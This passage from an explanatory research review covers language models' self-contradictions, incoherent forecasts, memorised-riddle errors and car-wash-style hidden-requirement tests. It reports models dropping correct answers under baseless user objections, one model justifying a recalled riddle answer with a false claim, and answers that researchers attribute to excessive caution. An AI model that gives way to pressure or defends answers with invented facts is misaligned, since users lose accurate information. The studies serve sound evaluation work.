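- *Transitivity.* A model that accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal should accept that a golden retriever is a mammal.
- *Composition.* A model's answer to a whole problem should match the answer it reaches from its own answers to the parts. If it says that 7 × 8 is 56, it should give the same answer to 7 × 8 + 5 as to 56 + 5.

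*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) generates tests of negation and transitivity automatically from databases of facts. It adds tests of mutual exclusivity, in which only one of two claims can be true.

Contradictory probabilities can cost money. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a bill will pass and 0.5 that it will not. A gambler who treats these as fair prices will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the bill passes, and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it fails. The pair costs $1.10 and exactly one ticket pays, so the gambler loses $0.10 either way. If the probabilities added up to 0.9, someone could buy both tickets from the gambler and make the same sure profit. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, or free of contradictions, exactly when nobody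 can make a Dutch book against it.

### Logically equivalent questions

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, tested models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 families for two kinds of consistency. Hypothetical consistency is a model's ability to predict what it would say in another context. To test it, they asked a model how it would answer a given prompt and compared the prediction with its actual answer. To test compositional consistency, they used the composition check above, replacing part of a problem with the model's own answer to that part and checking whether the final answer stayed the same. The models did poorly on both. According to the summary in *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), the smaller GPT-3 models were close to guessing when they had to recognise their own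 answers, and even GPT-4 often failed the composition check on arithmetic.

Contradictions are rarer in reasoning models but still occur. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on comparing points on a line or a plane and identifying relationships in a family tree. All the smaller models were highly inconsistent, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini sometimes contradicted themselves too.

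Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, looked for the logical operations that lead models to contradict themselves. They wrote 350 questions and four variants of each. One question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. One variant replaces the if-then statement with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which means the same thing. Another asks whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet". A third asks whether the ground is not wet, which reverses the answer, and a fourth changes the grammar slightly. The model had to answer yes, no or "cannot be determined".

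| Model and setting | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning off | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 mini was consistent on 98.7% of the grammatical changes but only 72.4% of the contrapositives. Telling it to think step by step raised its score on all five versions by 1.4 points, while high reasoning effort raised it by 25.

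GPT-5.4's overall score did not change with high effort because two large changes offset each other. On questions with stacked negations, the share of sets it got entirely right rose from 50% to 94%. On questions about "all" and "some", it fell from 92% to 20% because the model answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions. Gu and Chen count all 119 answers as mistakes and attribute them to excessive caution. Some may be defensible, since logicians disagree about whether "all A are B" implies that any A exists. Excluding the "all" and "some" questions, GPT-5.4 got 97.7% of sets entirely right at high effort and 85.7% with reasoning off.

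The strict score measures accuracy as well as consistency, so a model that answered "cannot be determined" to every version of a question would fail the set without contradicting itself. Gu and Chen did not test people, who might also struggle with a sentence containing three negations.

The form of a negation can affect a model's accuracy as much as the number of negations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix, such as "un-", or as the word "not".

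Models also apply different standards when they write proofs and when they check them. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), some inference rules required two statements, one of which negated the other. Either statement could be the negation, but every model sometimes got this wrong. Grok 4, for example, acted as if only one particular statement could be the negation. The researchers compare this to a split brain, in which a model writes proofs "with one brain and checks them with another". This matters for any system that relies on a model to check its own work.

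### Forecasts that do not add up

Researchers can use Dutch books to measure contradictions in forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within certain ranges. There were four basic ranges and 14 events that combined them. They asked each question in a separate conversation.

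In one especially incoherent case, the forecasts were 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for either. The first two add up to 0.7833. Someone who bought tickets on the first two events and sold one on the third at these prices would make 0.0334 whatever the stock did.

The researchers' score is the largest guaranteed profit divided by the total amount staked. Here the three bets were one unit each, so the score is about 0.011. In the bill example, a profit of 0.1 on two such bets gives 0.05. The score also equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the forecast that changes most. Lowering 0.6 and 0.5 by 0.05 each gives 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1.

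GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, had the best average score, at 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2 had the worst, at 0.199, so on average, making its 14 forecasts coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. Newer and stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar ran every model at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each model reasoned. They did not test the later models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

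More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although the differences in accuracy were much smaller. Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, because a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong.

Chance variation between runs was not the main cause of these contradictions, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs reduced them only a little. Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, so the model could evidently make its forecasts fit together when it saw all the questions. In separate conversations it could not see its other answers, so the forecasts would agree only if it derived them from the same estimate each time.

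Irrelevant remarks from the user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent. Some remarks increased the incoherence score about tenfold. One of the most damaging was a guess of 70% from a user who admitted to knowing little about forecasting. A relevant news headline about the company also made the forecasts significantly less coherent.

These results cover only stock returns, and the experiments with prompts used only GPT-OSS-120B. But other forecasting tests show a similar pattern. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Daniel Paleka and colleagues that found substantial violations even in models that reason at length. It also cites a study in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced the violations, although the training did not reward consistency.

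### Changing an answer under pressure

A model can also contradict itself within a conversation when a user objects to its answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers sent eight objections in random order, none of which contained an argument or a new fact. Some only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), some claimed that an expert or most people disagreed, and some proposed a particular wrong answer.

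| Model | Correct answers that changed at least once | Average accuracy over the eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6% | 98.9% |
| Grok 3 | 7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 96.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 14% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 96.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 20% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 52% | 86.3% |

Most of the reasoning models were steadier than GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning mode, which averaged 91.3% over the eight rounds. Claude 4.5 had the highest accuracy before the objections and the lowest after them. The comparison may be unfair to it, because the researchers used default settings, under which Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not reason. For every model, the most common pattern was to give a wrong answer for at least two rounds and then return to the right one.

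Proposing a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective objection against every model. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall. Claude 4.5 was particularly likely to give way when told that most people disagreed.

Changing an answer is reasonable if the user has supplied a fact or an argument, or if the model rechecks its work and can point to an error. Even an objection without a reason is some evidence that the answer is wrong, since users probably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Such an objection may justify rechecking the problem or being a little less confident, but it rarely justifies switching to another answer. Switching back and forth eight times in response to eight such objections cannot be good reasoning.

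Li and colleagues challenged models only on correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have earned a perfect score. A full test would also challenge wrong answers with good arguments and reward models for changing them. A model's confidence is little help in deciding when it should keep its answer. The researchers found that the probability a model assigned to its answer averaged 93.5% and hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

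*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem. It gave eight models evidence about a cyberattack over four to six turns and asked after each turn which group was responsible. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and two went from correct to wrong. Even the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got only 44% of its final answers right, so the models were mostly sticking to wrong answers. Reasoning was turned off, or set to its minimum for Gemini. The models may also have lacked the knowledge of the groups needed to use the later evidence, in which case the result doesn't show that they resist changing their answers.

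### Contradictions within a chain of thought

A contradiction inside a chain of thought does little harm if the model notices it and corrects the mistake. A contradiction that it leaves standing means that at least one step is wrong, and the answer may depend on that step. Salimi and colleagues measure the two separately. One LLM judge splits the chain into steps, and another gives each step two scores:

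- *Unresolved contradiction* is 1 if a later step contradicts the claim in this step and the model never acknowledges the conflict. Otherwise it is 0.
- *Backtracking* is the number of times in this step that the model recognises an error in its own earlier reasoning and changes direction. Rejecting a possible answer because of the evidence does not count.

Suppose the second step of a chain gives a train's departure time as 9:40, but the sixth gives it as 9:20 and adds a 50-minute journey to get an arrival time of 10:10. If the chain ends there, the second step scores 1 for an unresolved contradiction, and the chain's rate is one step in six. If a seventh step reads "Wait, it left at 9:40, so it arrives at 10:30", the judge records one case of backtracking in that step and no unresolved contradiction. The contradiction score marks a conflict between two steps but doesn't identify which one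 is wrong. In the first version, it goes to the second step, which has the right time.

The study applied these scores to questions that ask for the best explanation of some evidence, such as a diagnosis or the culprit in a mystery. Unresolved contradictions were more common in reasoning chains that led to wrong answers, and the difference appeared in the first few steps. Backtracking was also more common in these chains, particularly around the middle. Hard questions probably produce more backtracking and more errors, so this doesn't mean that backtracking causes errors.

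The scores are uncertain because the researchers reviewed samples of the judge's output but did not systematically measure its accuracy. One of their examples of an unresolved contradiction also fits the definition poorly. GPT-5.6 Luna names the wrong thief in the first sentence and then interprets all the evidence to match. This is poor reasoning, but no later step clearly contradicts an earlier one.

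In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) found evidence that repairs can help. They studied competition mathematics problems, mostly with a small 4-billion-parameter model, and looked for what they call answer drift, in which a chain reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. Phrases such as "which is impossible" and "can't be right" were somewhat more frequent in wrong chains than in correct chains of the same length. These counts don't show whether the model then fixed the problem, so they are compatible with both useful and useless self-correction.

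The researchers then retrained the model with a method that rewards the parts of a chain that lead to a right answer and penalises the parts that lead away from one. Standard reinforcement learning gives every part the same reward, even if the model found the right answer halfway through and then abandoned it. After the new training, the model's correct chains contained an average of 0.92 contradictions followed by a resolution, compared with 0.47 after standard training. Its accuracy, averaged over four sets of problems, was only 0.5 points higher than with one standard method and 1.3 points higher than with another.

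### Contradictions in the question

Sometimes the information a model receives contradicts itself, as when two documents disagree. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested whether 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, would detect such contradictions. The largest had 27 billion parameters, so none was a frontier system.

A typical prompt contained five rules: if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2, and so on up to X5. The researchers also told the model that X0 is true and X2 is false, then asked whether X5 is true. X0 and the first two rules imply that X2 is true, so the premises conflict. The researchers counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer and "True" or "False" as wrong. The models had to infer the conflict because the prompt contained no direct statement that X2 was true.

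Most models could follow a chain of 128 rules almost perfectly without a contradiction. When the prompt contained a contradiction, six of the seven models without reasoning never answered "Indeterminate", and the seventh did so once in 320 attempts. These seven models usually followed the chain and answered "True". The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Several did better when the contradiction came at the end of the prompt, and others when it came first.

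These low scores do not prove that the models missed the contradiction. The prompt offered "Indeterminate" as an option but included no instruction to use it when premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is formally defensible. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both points. A fairer test would also ask the model directly whether the premises are consistent. The researchers leave the question of whether frontier models would do better for future work.

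### Right answers with wrong steps

A model asked for 15% of 80 might say that 10% is 9 and 5% is 3, then add them to get 12. The answer is right because the two errors cancel. A test that checks only the final answer would give full marks, and training that rewards only the final answer would reinforce both mistakes.

An LLM judge or a process reward model (a model trained to score individual steps) can catch such errors by grading each step. Many tests require the grader to find the first error, because later steps may inherit it. In the example, the first error is the claim that 10% of 80 is 9.

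Models often fail to find the first error in a chain of reasoning. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 600 problems from the PRMBench benchmark. The models classified between 70% and 82% of individual steps correctly, but they identified the first error less often: 66% of the time for o4-mini, 64% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 61% for GPT-5.4 nano and 58% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. They were better at spotting logically invalid steps (71% to 77%) than at spotting problems such as missing conditions or deceptive information (48% to 59%). All four are small, fast or older models, so the best current models may do better.

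The researchers also gave the grader the correct final answer. This made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and they conclude that flaws in reasoning come from its structure, not from uncertainty about the answer. But grading someone else's steps is a different task from writing one's own. The correct answer also gives a grader little help if the solution already reaches it, as in the example with 15% of 80.

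### Tracking which step depends on which

A reasoning step may look reasonable on its own but conflict with an assumption made much earlier, and many graders don't explicitly record those assumptions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, built a system that does. A language model first translates each step into a standard form, such as "derive this fact" or "assume this". An ordinary program then adds the step to a tree, connecting it to the earlier result it depends on. Since the tasks are puzzles with exact rules, the program can also check whether a step follows from the results above it and whether a branch can still lead to a solution.

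In one chain, Qwen3-8B was working out who lives in which house. It split the problem into two cases at step 66, then at step 90 drew a conclusion that contradicted its assumption for the first case. *ARBOR* detected this because the tree connected step 90 to that assumption. A process reward model missed the error and instead flagged step 112, where Qwen3-8B correctly abandoned the first case.

Four human experts reviewed steps that the methods had flagged as unsupported. They confirmed 78% of those that *ARBOR* flagged and 9% of those that the process reward model flagged. The reward model was at a disadvantage because it was built for mathematics, and the test used logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning problems.

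The tree also shows whether an error affects the answer. A mistake is much more serious on the path to the answer than on a branch the model later abandons, where it may do no harm. In these puzzles, conclusions that did not follow from earlier results were on the path to most wrong answers but few right ones. Qwen3-8B often checked its own work, but its checks caught fewer than a third of these errors on each of the three tasks.

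All the main results come from this one small model. The researchers would have to adapt the translation step to study another model family, and the method works only if a program can decide which steps are valid. Neither this study nor the others on reasoning steps tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so they do not show how often the strongest models leave a contradiction uncorrected. *ARBOR* also cannot yet be used on open-ended work, where such contradictions would be hardest to notice.

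## Do models solve the problem given or recall one that looks like it?

A model can write a chain of thought with no contradictions and still answer the wrong question. When a problem closely resembles a famous one, the model may give the famous problem's solution even though a changed detail makes it wrong. Researchers test for this shortcut by altering well-known questions so that the remembered answer is wrong.

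### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles from the internet and wrote an altered version of each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, the next day, so no trick is needed. Another riddle asks what has keys but can't open locks (a piano), and its altered version asks what has keys and can open locks (a locksmith, for example).

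Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and an LLM judge marked the replies. The researchers also gave 100 adults at Princeton University six questions each, three genuine and three altered. The participants answered on paper with no time limit.

The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%, respectively.

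| Solver | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Genuine riddles recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
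| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

In 90.8% of their mistakes on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none. People tended to make the opposite mistake, though less consistently, taking the question literally in 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the altered riddles than people did, and far more than the other eight models, which averaged about 46%. The failure is common among these models but not inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the genuine riddles and lowest on the altered ones, so it would have ranked first on a test with only genuine riddles.

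Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a thinking mode for these results. The models also had just one sentence for their explanation, which left almost no room to check a first idea, whereas people could take as long as they liked. The experiment therefore shows how models answer immediately, but not whether reasoning would correct those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, may have led because it was reasoning. The researchers explicitly disabled thinking only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings, and some Gemini models reason by default. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 47.0%.

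Some of the questions have more than one defensible answer. Fascendini and colleagues accepted alternatives that worked, so a model could get credit for saying that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday and that he left on a Monday. When they accepted only the intended answers, accuracy still fell sharply on the altered riddles.

### Does memorising a riddle cause the mistake?

The researchers tested which riddles the models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asking for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 13 of the 30 almost exactly, while Qwen3.5 recited one. All nine models completed the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears.

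Models that recited more riddles also solved more of them, but this could be because stronger models are better at both remembering and reasoning. However, the more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered twin. General ability can't easily explain this difference, because it should help with both versions. Each one-standard-deviation increase in recitation accuracy multiplied the odds of solving the riddle by 1.43 and the odds of solving its twin by 0.76. For a twin that a model would otherwise solve half the time, that means a drop from 50% to about 43%.

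But the effect is modest, and memorising a riddle does not always lead to the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86.0% of the altered ones, compared with 34.6% for Opus.

Models make the same mistake on longer puzzles. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. The leading models of the time solved nearly all the originals. On the altered versions, the reasoning model o3 scored 59.7% and GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, scored 29.5%. The gap suggests that reasoning helps, although o3 and GPT-4o differ in other ways.

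In one well-known riddle, a room of lions that have not eaten for three years is the safest choice, because the lions must be dead. *PHANTOM RECALL* changed three years to three days. One model still chose the lions, saying that after three days they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. Lions often go that long between meals, so the model had supported the old answer with a false claim.

### The car-wash question

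A question can also mislead a model by resembling a common type of question rather than a famous puzzle. In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. All four recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Walking is usually good advice for 50 metres, but here the car has to get to the car wash too.

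The AI company Opper then put the question to 53 models (Wunderlich, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). On the first attempt, 11 answered correctly. When each model had ten more attempts, five were right every time and 33 were never right. GPT-5 was right seven times.

Some correct answers were based on reasons unrelated to where the car was. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument about food but recommended walking.

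### Distance and the hidden requirement

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how distance affects the answers of seven open-weight models, for which they could read off the exact probability of each answer. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

The score for each question is the logarithm of the model's probability for "walk" minus the logarithm of its probability for "drive", so a positive score means that "walk" is more probable. At 10 metres from the car wash, Qwen3-32B's score was 4.9, which means it gave "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive".

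In all seven models, the car-wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop score. If the need to bring the car decided the answer, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance and would hardly change. That need did lower the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, making driving more likely, but in six of the models the effect was too weak to outweigh a short distance.

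| Model | Car-wash score at 10 m | Coffee-shop score at 10 m | First distance at which it drives to the car wash | First distance at which it drives for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. But it only weakly preferred walking to the coffee shop, even from 10 metres away, so a small shift toward driving was enough to change its answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the model weighs the same two influences differently, and that the requirement alone does not determine its answer.

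This conclusion is plausible, but the slope of a curve is weak evidence for it. Someone who knows that the car has to come along could still be more certain about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres. The six models that preferred walking at short distances are clearer evidence. The method also required models to answer immediately, without written reasoning, which may have made them look worse than they are. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to the coffee shop even at 100 kilometres. The format also seems to matter, because GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test.

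### Removing the hidden requirement

A model that always recommends driving gets the original question right even if it ignores the need to bring the car. A tester can detect this by asking whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The car isn't needed for that errand, so a model that always recommends driving will get the new question wrong.

Li and colleagues first built a set of 500 prompts called HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark). The hidden requirements are of five kinds: an object must be at the destination, the proposed method must be able to do the job (a person can't carry a sofa home on foot), a precondition must hold, the business must offer the service, or a necessary step or time window must not be missed (the shop may be closed). Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the 142 basic prompts with a hidden requirement. In 19 scenarios with three versions of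 the misleading detail, accuracy rose from 70.0% when the detail was strong to 84.3% when it was weak.

HOB also includes prompts without the requirement, but many of these differ from the originals in other ways. CORE-100 is designed to avoid this problem. It contains 100 minimal pairs, which are two versions of a prompt that differ in one fact. One pair is about moving a couch in one version and a lamp in the other. Five people rated each version, and at least four had to agree on the best option. Two more people checked that only the intended fact had changed.

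In each pair, one option meets the requirement (driving, in the car-wash example) and the other is easier (walking). Let p_A be the probability that the model chooses the first option when the requirement applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same option when the requirement has gone. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1, because it always chooses the first option when the requirement applies and never when it doesn't. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy on the two versions. The model is right with probability p_A when the requirement applies and 1 − p_R when it doesn't, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + S)/2.

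Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and its balanced accuracy was (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. A model that always chose to drive would have a p_A and p_R of 1. It would score 100% on the original questions, but its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as random guessing.

Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026. The last column of the table covers only the 16 scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination.

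| Model | Chose the required option when it was needed (p_A) | Chose it when it was not needed (p_R) | Selectivity | p_A when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.795 | 96% |
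| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.653 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 | not reported |

Every model applied a removed requirement more often than it missed one that was present. A test with only the original questions would therefore have overestimated all of them. It would also have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth.

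DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model with a higher selectivity than the human raters. The difference is too small to show that it is better than people, because its 95% confidence interval (0.82 to 0.92) includes the human score. So do the intervals for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The human score is probably too high, since the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios and dropped those on which people disagreed. The comparison between models is also weakened because each ran at its default reasoning setting, and DeepSeek-R1 reasons by default while Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not.

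Paired questions can also mislead an LLM judge. In a separate check, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a description of the hidden requirement and asked it to grade answers to both versions. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on the version where the requirement no longer applied. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, it graded all 480 test answers correctly.

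### Objects that have to be there

Models most often missed the requirement when an object had to be present, as in the car-wash question. In CORE-100, the ten models chose the right option 73% of the time in these scenarios and 92% to 100% of the time in the other kinds. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

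Models show the same weakness on HOB. The 14 models tested averaged 61.5% when an object had to be present, compared with 82% to 93% for the other requirements. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%.

In CORE-100, the models wrongly applied this kind of requirement 19% of the time, compared with 21% to 28% for the other kinds, a difference that could be due to chance. A general preference for the easier option in these scenarios is therefore unlikely to explain the results. However, the breakdown by type was exploratory, and 16 scenarios is a small number. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in all 16 when the object had to be present, so this weakness also varies greatly between models.

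### Do models know the fact they miss?

A model might recommend walking because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it does not apply what it knows. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the missing fact to the prompt without giving away the answer, for instance by mentioning that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 96.7%, and GPT-5.4's from 91.6% to 97.0%. An irrelevant remark of similar length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference, so the models could evidently use the fact when the prompt stated it.

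In one reply in Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then recommended walking. This suggests that even mentioning the fact may not be enough for a model to answer correctly.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call this kind of failure salience bias, in which a prominent detail, often a number, distracts a model from an unstated requirement. They wrote 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, and added numbers that invited a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined the request 54.8% of the time. Eight models did so less than 30% of the time, and models did worse on requests with more numbers. The researchers selected requests that had already caused a model to fail, so these figures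 do not show how often models fail in ordinary use.

Wu and colleagues argue that models usually have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. They tested this on cases in which four models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway. When asked directly about the underlying fact, without the original task, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is not very surprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem in those cases. The experiment left out the failures in which a model never mentioned it, where missing knowledge would be a more likely cause. The couch experiment is better evidence because it did not select cases this way.

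Reminding a model to check the requirement does not reliably work either. With one such prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 runs, but *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the same prompt worked at most 30% of the time inside a longer one.

### Do people make the same mistakes?

One reply to these results is that people misread questions too. To test this, Opper had a polling company ask 10,000 people the car-wash question, and 71.5% chose to drive. This was close to GPT-5's seven out of ten, and only seven of the 53 models did better.

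The human score depends heavily on how carefully people answer. Opper's participants chose between two buttons, and Wunderlich says they had no time to think. Li and colleagues' trained, paid raters chose the right option 96.5% of the time on questions with a hidden requirement, but those were different questions. Treating either figure as the general human level would be misleading.

Most people in Opper's sample were right, so a majority vote among them would give the correct answer. But 33 of the models were wrong in all ten runs, so a majority vote over repeated runs of one of them would not help.

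People can also fall back on a familiar version of a question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer two, although the ark was Noah's, a mistake psychologists call the Moses illusion. *The Riddle Riddle* provides little evidence about this kind of mistake in people, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants had no memorised solution to mislead them, whereas the models had memorised many of the riddles. A fairer comparison would first teach people the original riddles and then give them the altered versions.

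### When is it sensible to answer a different question?

Another reply is that treating an odd question as a familiar one can be reasonable. People make typing errors, and a helpful assistant should often answer the question they meant to ask.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely an error is. Suppose that of every 100 people who send something like the cowboy riddle, 99 want the original and one really means "Monday". If 1% of the 99 type "Monday" by mistake, about half of the messages that say "Monday" come from people who wanted the original, so answering the original would be a reasonable guess. If typing errors are rarer, or altered riddles more common, answering the question as written becomes the better guess.

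One puzzle in *PHANTOM RECALL* shows how hard such cases can be to judge. In the original, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the question is how likely they are to collide. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. Three leading models gave the original puzzle's answer, 75%. One response stated the assumption that the phrase meant "randomly pick a direction". This is a reasonable interpretation of an odd sentence, and a user could see the assumption and object to it.

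Fascendini and colleagues considered a version of this argument, that riddle-like questions usually do call for a trick. They reply that a model relying on this pattern is still not checking whether the question in front of it needs one. Their reply is not enough for a question that looks like a typing error, because checking the content might favour the familiar reading. It is stronger for most of their altered riddles, which make sense as written and often differ from the original by more than one word. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also show that a model can answer altered riddles literally without getting worse at genuine ones.

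The car-wash question is less of a trick, but it also allows an unusual reading. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended walking in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an online poll of models. In another poll by Opper, the model recommended driving but added that walking would make sense if the user only wanted to buy supplies and wash the car at home. Models in *The Riddle Riddle* would have lost credit for answering the likely reading and then covering the other, because the prompt required a single definitive answer and the judge marked any reply with more than one as wrong.

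## Do models fail when a maths problem is renumbered or reworded?

A tester can change the names and numbers in a maths problem but keep the method the same, so anyone who understands the original should also solve the new version. This is a milder change than riddles need, where the tester has to change what the riddle asks to catch a model reciting the answer. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether language models pass the maths test. They disagree partly over statistics and partly over whether the new versions are harder than the originals.

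### GSM-Symbolic

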